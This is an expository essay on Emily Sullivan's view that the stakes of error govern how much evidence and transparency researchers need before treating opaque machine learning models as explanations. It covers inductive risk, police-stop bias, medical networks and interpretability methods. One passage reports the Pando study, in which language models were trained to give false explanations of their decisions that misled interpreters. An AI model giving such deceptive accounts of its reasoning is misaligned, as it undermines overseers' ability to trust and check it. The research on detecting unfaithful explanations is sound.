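# Emily Sullivan on inductive risk, values and opaque machine learning models

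## Opaque models, scientific understanding and the risk of error

Machine learning models are computer programs that learn from large collections of examples to classify or predict, and scientists use them to study subjects ranging from particle collisions to medical records. Many are so complex that not even their builders can tell how they reach their results. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan asks when this opacity prevents us from using such a model to explain or understand the world. She argues that this depends partly on the social and ethical consequences of being wrong. The worse an error would be, the more outside evidence researchers need that the model fits the world, and the more they need to know about how it works.

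Sullivan was at Eindhoven University of Technology when the paper appeared. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Emily Sullivan* page, she joined Edinburgh in 2025 and is a senior lecturer in philosophy there. In the paper, she asks only about explanation and understanding. She sets aside the separate question of whether a hospital or a police force may use a model. A doctor, for example, might have good reason to rely on a diagnostic program that explains nothing about the disease.

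### What people can fail to know about a program

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Kathleen Creel is concerned with systems that are opaque even to skilled people who have full access to them. She leaves out cases where companies hide their code or users lack the training to read it. Creel treats opacity as a lack of transparency, the degree to which people can know how a system works, and divides transparency into three kinds.

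Suppose a school has a program that ranks pupils by average mark. A teacher has functional transparency if she knows the rule the program follows: add up each pupil's marks, divide by the number of exams, and sort from highest to lowest. She has structural transparency if she knows how the code carries out that rule, including what a ready-made averaging function does with a blank cell. She has run transparency if she knows what happened in one particular run, on one machine with one set of data, for example that the wrong pupil came top because a clerk typed 19 instead of 91.

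People can have any one of these without the others. The teacher may know the rule without having seen the code, and a programmer who has read every line of the code will not find the typing error there. Creel's examples of problems at the level of the run include cosmic rays that corrupt data aboard balloon-borne telescopes, and reoffending risk scores that inherit racial bias from arrest records.

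Deep neural networks are hard to know in a different way. They consist of many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Someone who had the weights could trace every unit's response to a picture, at least in a smaller network, and still have no idea why the network put the picture in one class and not another. That person would lack functional transparency, the kind of transparency Sullivan mainly has in mind in 2022.

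### Understanding the world with a model nobody fully understands

Whether this matters depends on what it takes for a model to explain something. Sullivan adopts, as a working hypothesis, a view common among philosophers of science that a model explains when it captures counterfactual dependences that are true of its target. The target is the phenomenon, or the question about it, that researchers want the model to explain. A counterfactual dependence is a relation of the form "if this had been different, that would have been different". For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm fairly well, but the storm does not depend on the barometer's needle, because it would still have come if someone had jammed the needle. A model that relied on the needle could therefore forecast storms but, on this view, would not explain them.

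This view does not by itself require anyone to see inside the model. Sullivan's earlier paper, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, had argued that opacity does not necessarily prevent understanding. One of her examples is a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 5,040. A program can calculate this recursively, by reducing the problem to 7 times the factorial of 6, then the factorial of 6 to 6 times the factorial of 5, and so on, multiplying only after it reaches the simplest case. Or it can work iteratively and keep a running product. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to check the program's progress midway, which only the iterative version allows. But a climate scientist whose model uses factorials can explain a weather pattern without knowing which method the computer used, because the scientist's question is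 about the climate rather than the program.

Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter are scattered on a board. A counter moves to the nearest empty square whenever more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the process repeats until nothing moves. The board ends up segregated, even though counters stay where they are when a smaller majority of their neighbours are of the other kind. Schelling first designed the model for coins on a checkerboard. Others have since programmed it in many ways, and nobody can predict where a given counter will finish. Sullivan argues that this ignorance does no harm, because the explanation depends on the overall pattern and not on the path of any one counter.

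Schelling's model shows how a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation, which shows how real cities do become segregated, requires evidence that real people move house because of these preferences. There was no such evidence when Schelling introduced the model, and tests in the early 1990s supplied only a limited amount. Sullivan calls this lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty". If all actual segregation had turned out to come from institutional racism, the model would not explain segregation in any real city, even though its rules would be the same and people would still understand them.

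That thought experiment shows that a transparent model can fail to give understanding, but not that an opaque one can succeed. For the latter, Sullivan relies on the factorial and coin examples, where we know the rule and lack only the lower-level details. She concedes that Schelling's model could hardly explain anything if all anyone knew of it were that scattered dots go in and clustered dots come out, so she has to show that deep neural networks are not that opaque. She argues that the builders choose the network's structure and training method, know how they tested it, and can indirectly probe which features of the data it uses. She concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding, which the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart dispute.

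One of her real cases is Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of some 700,000 hospital patients to predict which of 78 conditions a person will develop. "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work," said Joel Dudley, one of its developers. The model did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The developers guessed that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests did little to distinguish patients. Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for the disease. Her remedy is more outside evidence, such as clinical trials, long-term studies of patients and further statistical models. This seems right but incomplete, because a worry that the model relies on a proxy is also a worry about its inner workings. The 2022 paper discusses that side of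 the problem at greater length.

### How sure is sure enough?

Sullivan ended the earlier paper by noting that all her cases carried a risk of harmful error, and that the effect of such risks on understanding deserved more attention. She examines that effect in the 2022 paper, using an argument much older than machine learning.

Richard Rudner (1953) gave the argument from inductive risk its classic form in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Part of a scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a batch of medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has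 no defects.

Rudner argued against what philosophers now call the value-free ideal. Its defenders accept that non-epistemic (social, ethical and political) values may guide which questions scientists study and what they may do to their subjects. But they hold that only epistemic values, such as accuracy or explanatory power, should count in judging whether the evidence supports a claim. If Rudner is right, that judgment should also take into account the moral consequences of error.

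An obvious objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Richard Jeffrey still pressed the objection in 1956. As Carl Hempel (1981) recounts in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, Jeffrey argued that the same tablets might go to a sick child or a sick pet, so no single level of evidence can be high enough for every use of the hypothesis that they are safe. Hempel thought this showed that Rudner had conflated accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. But he also thought that even a scientist who only calculates probabilities must accept at least the statements that report the evidence.

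Hempel coined the term "inductive risk" in 1965 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. There are four possible outcomes, since a hypothesis can be accepted or rejected and can be true or false, and he held that no rule for deciding makes sense until someone has assigned a value to each. In an example from the 1981 paper, the evidence gives a probability of 0.75 that a batch of tablets is safe and effective. He values accepting this hypothesis at +200 if it is true and −1,000 if it is false, and rejecting it at −60 if it is true and +300 if it is false. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1,000, or −100 (the paper prints −150, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion), and rejecting has an expected value of +30. The firm should therefore reject the hypothesis, even though it is three times as likely to be true as false.

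But Hempel drew a narrower conclusion than Rudner. He held that only epistemic values count in pure research, namely truth, information, simplicity and explanatory power. This matters for Sullivan because explaining and understanding seem to be clear examples of pure research. An answer to Hempel has to show that moral consequences bear on what scientists accept even when they are not choosing a course of action.

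Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors, because they have authority and other people act on what they affirm. She also finds inductive risk in the stages of research that come well before a conclusion. In animal studies of dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, a strict standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives, which lead to needless regulation, but more false negatives, which lead to damaged public health. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. Counting tumours also took judgment. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and arrived at different totals, and the seven experts of 1990 settled their disagreements by majority vote. Douglas gives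 values only an indirect role in such decisions. A wish to protect the public can affect which error scientists choose to risk when the evidence is uncertain, but it doesn't count as evidence that dioxins cause cancer.

Kevin Elliott writes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that most philosophers who work on the topic now think the value-free ideal is untenable. It still has defenders, including Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*

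None of this says how much evidence is enough. As Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, point out, philosophers have mostly conducted the debate informally. Eric Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, reads Rudner's argument as a piece of decision theory all along, and decision theory does have a standard rule. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and rejecting an expected cost of p × R. The principle, which Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states for programs that classify, is to take the option with the lower expected cost. So one should accept the hypothesis when

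p ≥ A / (A + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly accepting is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 0.99. The rule and these numbers are illustrations and do not come from Sullivan's paper, which gives no formula. The rule also fits Hempel's tablets if we measure how much worse each error is than the correct decision, which is 1,300 for wrongly accepting and 260 for wrongly rejecting. The threshold is then about 0.83, so a probability of 0.75 is too low to justify accepting the hypothesis.

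The threshold here depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so making both a thousand times worse doesn't change it. High stakes therefore require more evidence only when accepting a falsehood is the worse mistake. When missing a truth is worse, the threshold drops below one half, and someone who cares far more about public health than about the costs of regulation should accept on fairly modest evidence that dioxins are dangerous.

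Kaivanto and Steel stress that the evidence required also depends on the hypothesis's prior probability. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.9, a hypothesis that starts at even odds needs evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of one in ten needs evidence that is eighty-one times as likely, even though an error would be morally just as serious.

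## Accepting a model: why higher stakes call for more outside evidence

Others had already applied the argument from inductive risk to machine learning. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Justin Biddle (2020) argues that designers of machine learning systems have to make trade-offs that reflect their values. His main example is software that predicts which offenders will commit another crime. Critics of one such program, COMPAS, complained that its rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders differed between groups. But it met another standard of fairness, because people with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, whatever their group. Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that no program can meet both standards except in trivial cases, so somebody has to choose between them.

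In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Koray Karaca (2021) looks at programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. Training adjusts the program to make the total penalty for its errors on past cases as small as possible, and somebody has to decide how large a penalty each kind of error gets. If one patient in a hundred has cancer, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but useless, because it misses every cancer. Modellers therefore give a missed cancer a much larger penalty than a false alarm. But they can't work out from the data how much larger it should be, and different choices produce different programs from the same data.

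Karaca also finds values in the evaluation of finished programs. One program may detect more cancers while another raises fewer false alarms, and which is better depends on which mistakes are worse for the users. Since Karaca already covers whether a model is good enough for its users, Sullivan's paper adds the question of whether it is good enough to explain something. She calls deciding this "model acceptance." Karaca suggests that inductive risk doesn't typically matter in building models of natural phenomena, such as subatomic particles, because the phenomenon is the same whatever anyone does with the model. Sullivan argues that it does matter in deciding whether a model explains its target.

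### The external problem

The external problem of opacity, as Sullivan calls it, is the problem of showing that what a model relies on is true of its target. Her argument about it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's opacity limits our understanding of the target to the extent that we lack evidence connecting the two (link uncertainty).
2. Anyone who judges this evidence strong enough accepts a hypothesis that may be false.
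3. When such a mistake would have social or ethical consequences, those consequences should affect how much evidence is enough.
4. So non-epistemic values help to determine how serious a model's opacity is, even if the target and the researchers' interests stay the same.

The first premise comes from Sullivan's earlier paper and is the one that Räz and Beisbart dispute. The third is Rudner's. Sullivan works out what follows if inductive risk is real, but doesn't defend the premise against its critics.

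Most people already accept that different people need different kinds of transparency. A patient and a programmer, for example, want to know different things about a diagnostic program. Sullivan makes the stronger claim that two researchers could ask the same question of the same model and still need different amounts of evidence, because a mistake would do more harm in one case. The stakes affect whether the available evidence is enough, and so whether opacity is still an obstacle.

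How researchers should address link uncertainty depends on the target. To find out what causes something, they will usually need ordinary empirical research that doesn't involve the model. If they only want to establish a strong correlation, it may be enough to check whether several models find it. They can also label their data more accurately or require a stricter level of statistical significance. Sullivan divides the task into checking whether the data are adequate for establishing a true counterfactual dependence and checking whether the dependences the model finds in the data are true of the target.

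### Checking the data: racial bias in police stops

Sullivan's example of the first check is a study in which Emma Pierson and colleagues analyzed nearly 100 million traffic stops in the United States between 2011 and 2018. The study used fairly conventional statistics, so it illustrates a problem with data rather than with opacity.

City police made 0.20 stops a year per black resident and 0.14 per white resident. This doesn't prove bias, since one group may spend more time on the road. The researchers therefore compared stops at the same time of day shortly before and after the clocks changed, when it was light on some evenings and dark on others. Officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark, so if they were singling out black drivers, the black share of stopped drivers should fall after nightfall. The share did fall; in Texas, it was about 25 per cent just before sunset and 20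 per cent just after dusk, according to NYU's *Black Drivers More Likely to Be Stopped by Police*. This comes close to directly testing a counterfactual dependence, namely that officers would have stopped fewer black drivers if they had been unable to see who was driving. The test can miss bias where street lamps make drivers visible at night. It can also miss bias if black drivers have more broken tail lights, because officers notice those more easily in the dark.

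The team also examined searches in six cities, where officers searched 9.5 per cent of the black drivers they stopped and 3.9 per cent of the white drivers. They found contraband in 13.9 per cent of their searches of black drivers and 18.2 per cent of their searches of white drivers, which suggests that they searched black drivers on weaker grounds. But success rates can mislead, which *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) calls the inframarginality problem. Suppose officers search anyone who is at least 10 per cent likely to be carrying contraband. If the white drivers who meet that standard are 75 per cent likely to have some and the black drivers who meet it are 50 per cent likely, searches of black drivers will succeed less often even though the standard is the same. Pierson's team therefore used a statistical model to estimate the standard itself. It estimated that officers in these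 cities searched white drivers when the chance of finding contraband was about 10 per cent, and black drivers when it was about 5 per cent.

All these results depend on the race the police recorded, which was often just the officer's impression. The Texas records were especially poor. They listed only 37 per cent of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 70 per cent in Colorado and 79 per cent in Arizona. The team used surnames to reclassify about 1.9 million Texas stops. It also recommended that police departments check their records by asking a third party to judge drivers' race from a sample of licence photographs.

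Sullivan argues that values enter here in two ways. First, if a study wrongly concludes that the police are unbiased, needed reforms won't happen. Second, to decide which record of someone's race is correct, researchers have to adopt a definition of race, which is a political matter with a long history of injustice. She stresses that this second decision is about which data best capture the target, not only about balancing false positives against false negatives.

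The second point may prove less than Sullivan needs. The officer's impression is arguably the right thing to record when studying whether officers treat people differently because of the race they perceive, but drivers' own descriptions are better for studying which communities bear the burden of police stops. Nearly everyone agrees that values may influence which of these targets researchers choose, whereas Sullivan's stronger claim requires the target to stay fixed. Her first point survives this objection, because researchers who have settled on perceived race still have to decide how many mistaken records they can tolerate, and that depends partly on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

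### Checking the dependences: moles and faces

For the second check, Sullivan compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues describe one of them in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017). They started with a network trained to recognise everyday objects on 1.28 million photographs, trained it further on about 127,000 images of skin disease, and tested it on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One test used images of 33 melanomas and 97 benign moles. For each image, 22 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient.

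The network gives a probability of cancer, and its users can choose the threshold at which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but causes more false alarms. For most of the dermatologists, there was some threshold at which the network did better than they did. Esteva and colleagues conclude that the network matches dermatologists at judging images, and say that it still needs testing in real clinics. Sullivan adds that it is accurate only on light skin because of bias in the training data.

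Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained the other network in 2018 to tell from photographs of faces whether people were gay or heterosexual. Sullivan reports that it was supposedly accurate when given five photographs of the same person. Wang and Kosinski hoped to support the prenatal hormone theory (misprinted as "parental" in Sullivan's paper), which holds that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation. If the same hormones also shape the face, faces and sexual orientation should be correlated.

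Sullivan states what the first network captures as a counterfactual: if certain visual patterns had been absent, the mole would not have been a melanoma. This is false as a causal claim, because covering a melanoma with make-up doesn't cure it. But it makes sense as a claim about which visible signs distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and Sullivan does describe the target as visual appearance. The hormone theory needs reliable signs and also evidence that the faces and the sexual orientations have a common cause.

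The outside evidence also differs. Doctors already rely on a mole's appearance when deciding whether to intervene, and medical research supports this practice. The supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation, however, is scientifically controversial. According to Sullivan, closer study showed that the face network relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. This undermines the support for the hormone theory, because a hairstyle reflects fashion and personal choice and may have nothing to do with hormone exposure in the womb. The network could be accurate without helping us understand where sexual orientation comes from.

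Sullivan also argues that a theory based on physiognomy, the practice of reading character from faces, needs more evidence than its competitors. The consequences of wrongly accepting a theory are often unknown and therefore hard to weigh, but people have used physiognomy to justify racism, sexism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination throughout the world.

This is also her most promising answer to Hempel, who thought that only epistemic values count in pure research. The harm happens if people take the theory to be established science, even if nobody installs the network at a border crossing.

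### Could scientists leave the stakes to others?

Jeffrey would have scientists report only how probable the hormone theory is. Hempel's point that they must still accept the evidence applies here too, and Daniel Steel, whom Karaca quotes, adds that they must also accept some background knowledge and a probability model. For example, before Pierson's team could estimate anything about Hispanic drivers in Texas, it had to decide which surnames to count as Hispanic, and it chose those for which at least 75 per cent of bearers identify as Hispanic. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey himself thought the view that scientists only supply probabilities faced "great difficulties".

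Steel's reply shows that scientists have to accept something, but not that their values make much difference to the result. Winsberg argues that value judgements affect the probabilities climate scientists derive from their models, while Wendy Parker objects that he exaggerates the effect. The size of the effect probably varies from case to case.

Scientists could also hedge, as Gregor Betz has proposed, by weakening their claims until hardly any doubt remains. "The network found a correlation in these photographs" is much safer than "the network supports the hormone theory". But Sullivan asks when a model explains its target, and scientists who make only the safer claim are no longer saying that it does. At best they have a how-possibly explanation. They also still face Rudner's problem of deciding when the remaining doubt is small enough.

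Gabbrielle Johnson goes further than Sullivan and argues that values are part of the design of learning algorithms themselves. Data alone never determine which general rule to draw from them, so designers have to add assumptions. Sterkenburg replies that these assumptions can be beliefs about the subject rather than values. The designers of an early network for reading handwritten digits assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere, which is a belief about images. Sterkenburg agrees that other choices have practical motives. The same designers measured errors in a way that suited their training method, which couldn't work with a simple count of mistakes.

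Sullivan's argument doesn't depend on who is right about this. Even if a learning algorithm were free of values, people would still have to decide whether to accept the model it produced. Sterkenburg leaves the argument from inductive risk aside, but he calls that decision a natural place to apply it.

Parker has since proposed the intermediate position that values may help set the problem scientists work on, but scientists should then solve it on epistemic grounds. Karaca draws a similar line between measuring how well a model fits the test data, which is purely epistemic, and judging whether the fit is good enough, which is not. Sullivan could accept either division, because values would still determine how much evidence a theory needs. For example, the history of physiognomy might lead a research community to set a high standard of evidence for theories about faces, and researchers could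 then check whether a particular theory meets it without considering the stakes again.

### When higher stakes lower the bar

Sullivan claims that the greater the inductive risk, the more evidence researchers need to connect a model to its target. By the threshold rule, this holds only when accepting a falsehood is worse than missing a truth. In the police case, she worries about missing a truth. Suppose it is three times as bad to overlook real bias as to report bias that doesn't exist. Researchers should then accept that the police are biased if the probability is at least 1/4, but accept that they are unbiased only if the probability of that is at least 3/4. They therefore need more evidence to clear the police, and less to find bias, than if the two errors were equally bad. Sullivan mentions the trade-off between the two kinds of error but doesn't qualify her claim to allow for it.

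The lower standard of evidence is also implausible. It might be sensible to reform a police force on a one-in-four chance that it is biased, but it would be strange to say that a model explains the force's behaviour when the model is three times as likely to be wrong as right. Sullivan could reply that explanation always requires some minimum of evidence, which the stakes can raise but not lower, and that researchers who fall short of it should suspend judgement. This would save the general claim, but it adds a premise, and she would need to explain why the harm of accepting a falsehood affects the standard when the harm of missing a truth does not.

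### Isolating the stakes

The comparison between moles and faces has a different weakness, which is that the two cases differ in more than their stakes. They also differ in their targets and in how much support the hypotheses had to begin with. Kaivanto and Steel's point about prior probability implies that a controversial theory needs more new evidence than a well-supported one, even if a mistake would hurt nobody. It also isn't obvious that the stakes are lower for moles. Esteva and colleagues report that melanoma kills more than 10,000 Americans a year, and that five-year survival falls from over 99 per cent when doctors detect it at the earliest stage to about 14 per cent at the latest. Sullivan could say that these are the stakes of using the network, not of accepting it as an explanation. Even so, the difference in outside evidence might explain why we react differently to the two cases,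 even if the stakes play no part.

Some of the harm in the face case would also occur if the theory were true. A government that persecutes gay people could do more damage with a network that works than with one that doesn't. Let A again be the cost of accepting a falsehood and R the cost of rejecting a truth, and let H be a harm that follows from acceptance whether or not the hypothesis is true. The threshold becomes (A + H) / (A + R). If A and R are both 10, the threshold is 0.5 without the extra harm, 0.7 if H is 4, and 1.1 if H is 12, in which case no evidence could be enough. The extra harm may be an excellent reason not to build the network, but it can't show that the evidence for the theory is weak, and an argument from inductive risk should count only the harm that comes from being wrong.

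A better test would keep the model, the question and the evidence the same and vary only the harm a mistake would cause. Suppose a network predicts from satellite photographs which lakes will develop toxic algae, and it seems to rely on how much farmland is nearby. Researchers in two countries have equally good data and want to know whether fertiliser is the cause. In one country nothing depends on the answer, but in the other the government will stop repairing its sewage works if scientists blame fertiliser, and people will fall ill if the scientists are wrong. Sullivan's argument implies that researchers in the second country need more outside evidence, such as water samples, before they accept that the model explains the algae. Hempel's view of pure research implies that both groups need the same amount, and that the danger to health matters only when the government decides whether to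 keep repairing the sewage works.

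## Looking inside a model: why higher stakes call for more transparency

The researchers in the algae example think that their network relies on how much farmland is near a lake. If it relies on something else, perhaps the colour of the water, the network would not explain the algae, even if water samples showed that fertiliser was the cause. Researchers therefore have to show that a model relies on what they say it relies on, which Sullivan calls the internal problem of opacity.

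Traditional models seldom raise this problem, because people build the dependences into them. Schelling chose the rule that moves his counters, so nobody had to discover it. In a neural network the dependences come from training, and researchers have to extract them afterwards. An extracted dependence is faithful if it matches how the model works, whether or not it is true of the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes the features responsible for the correct answer from those that influence a model's prediction.

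Sullivan claims that when inductive risk is higher, researchers need stronger evidence that the extracted dependences are faithful, and they need to know those dependences in finer detail. She thinks the face network requires more of both than the mole network does. Researchers with a high-stakes model should use a highly reliable extraction method even if it needs much more computing power than a less reliable one.

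Sullivan gives no calculation, but the threshold rule shows why stronger proof is needed. A model explains its target through a dependence only if the model relies on that dependence and the dependence is true of the target. The probability that both conditions hold can't be higher than the probability of either one. Suppose the stakes set a threshold of 0.9, and researchers are 85 per cent sure that the network relies on farmland. Then no amount of outside evidence will be enough. Being 95 per cent sure of each condition would just meet the threshold, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, being 85 per cent sure of each would be plenty.

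It is less clear that the stakes explain the need for finer detail. If researchers knew only that the face network uses the mouth, they could not tell whether it relies on the shape of the lips or on lipstick. They would need more detail to find out, even if nothing depended on the answer. But the stakes can affect how many such alternatives researchers have to rule out, and how certain they must be.

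### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's classification of it. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For example, if the score were three times the brightness of one pixel plus the brightness of another, the gradient would be 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second in every image.

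A network's score is not a simple sum like this, so the gradient describes only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. Suppose a network's melanoma score rises with the darkness of a mole up to a maximum and then stays there. For a very dark mole, a slight change in darkness doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. The map would then leave out darkness, even though it produced the diagnosis.

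Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. This network memorised over 95 per cent of those labels but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

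The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing a score back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps hardly changed when the weights were random. They had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

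Passing these tests is weak evidence that a saliency map is accurate, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent what the network does. Failing them isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers who want stronger evidence therefore have to test a method on images like their own.

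The evidence that the face network relied on grooming also came from saliency maps. Sullivan can still use it without being inconsistent, because if wrongly accepting the hormone theory is the worse error, withholding acceptance takes less evidence than granting it.

### Counterfactual explanations

In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining a model's decision by finding a small change to the input that would have reversed it. For example, a woman refused a loan might learn that the bank's model would have approved it if her income had been £5,000 higher. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the income and running the model again.

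But many such statements can be true of the same decision. Another search might find that she would have got the loan on her present income if her debts had been smaller. One explanation suggests that her income was the problem, and the other that it wasn't. Sullivan notes that the method can generate contradictory explanations, so researchers also need a way to decide which ones matter.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that measures of faithfulness can also conflict. One measure removes the features that an explanation lists as important and checks how far the model's score falls. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the score stays high. Suppose a network flags any mole that is dark or jagged, and an explanation gives darkness as the reason it flagged a particular mole. If that mole is also jagged, the explanation fails the first check, because the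 network would have flagged the mole anyway, but passes the second, because darkness alone was enough.

"Stronger proof of faithfulness" is therefore vague until someone chooses how to measure faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the model's output responds to a given set of changes, and if training has prepared the model for changes of that kind. The second condition matters because blacking out half a photograph, for instance, might produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response might reveal little about how it treats ordinary photographs. This definition would suit Sullivan's purpose, since higher stakes could call for a smaller tolerance or a wider set of changes.

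### How well newer methods work

Sullivan described the limits of these methods in 2022. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested newer methods on 720 small language models. They trained each model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. They also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully and others to give false explanations that cited irrelevant facts. The rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

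An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability method, and tried to work out the rule. A second AI system applied the agent's rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the second system's answer matched the model's decision.

| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Model untrained in explanation | Model trained to explain truthfully | Model trained to explain falsely |
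|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

The gradient methods helped a little. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can label, didn't help, and neither did circuit tracing, which follows influences through the network. The model's own explanation helped most when it was true, but a false explanation was worse than none. The agent's ability to use each method affects these figures, but Zhong and colleagues also measured how well it identified the relevant facts. For models untrained in explanation, relevance patching raised that score from 61.6 to 78.4.

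The models were small and the rules were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a medical network. But the rules were also simple and used clearly labelled facts, which should have made the task easier.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a test much like Adebayo's. They fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near random values and compared them with fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Features that people find easy to interpret may therefore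 not be the ones the network uses.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examines SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among features. For 116 autoencoder features, SHAP's ratings of importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the effects of changing the features. Its ratings of whether a feature raised or lowered the output had no detectable correlation with the actual direction of the effect. This is a serious gap for Sullivan's purposes because a counterfactual has to include which way the result would have changed.

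### Asthma and pneumonia

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) discusses a project that Gregory Cooper and colleagues described in 1997 and Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015. Medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and let the others recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a more interpretable model trained on the same data contained a rule that patients with asthma had a low risk of death. The rule was accurate because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into practice.

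Sullivan uses the case to illustrate link uncertainty. The project assumed that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This was dangerously false for asthma patients, and an especially astute reader might have noticed the problem without seeing any model. *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (Sullivan 2022) adds that the network found a real empirical link but did not represent the target. Among patients who received the usual hospital care, those with asthma were more likely to survive, but the researchers wanted to know who could safely stay at home.

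The case equally supports looking inside models. Outside evidence showed what was wrong with the asthma pattern, but the researchers needed to look inside a model to find it. They found it by reading a rule in a different model. To Sullivan's knowledge, nobody applied current explanation methods to the network itself, so its reliance on asthma remained an inference. The assumption about home treatment could also have failed for any group that received special care, and without knowing which features the network relied on, the researchers would not have known which groups to check.

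The decision not to use the network is separate from the question of whether to accept it as an explanation of what endangers pneumonia patients. Sullivan argues that accepting it is also risky, because accepting a wrong explanation could do harm.

### Understanding the world without understanding the network

Räz and Beisbart reject the claim in Sullivan's earlier paper that people already understand neural networks well enough to understand the world with them. They argue that networks differ from her factorial program, whose rule takes one line to state, so someone can know what it calculates without knowing how it works. Nobody can state such a rule for a network that reads handwritten digits. Even if each image has only 28 × 28 pixels, all black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images, and the standard collection has labels for 70,000. Schelling's model also differs from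 a network, because he chose its rules and people can reason with them.

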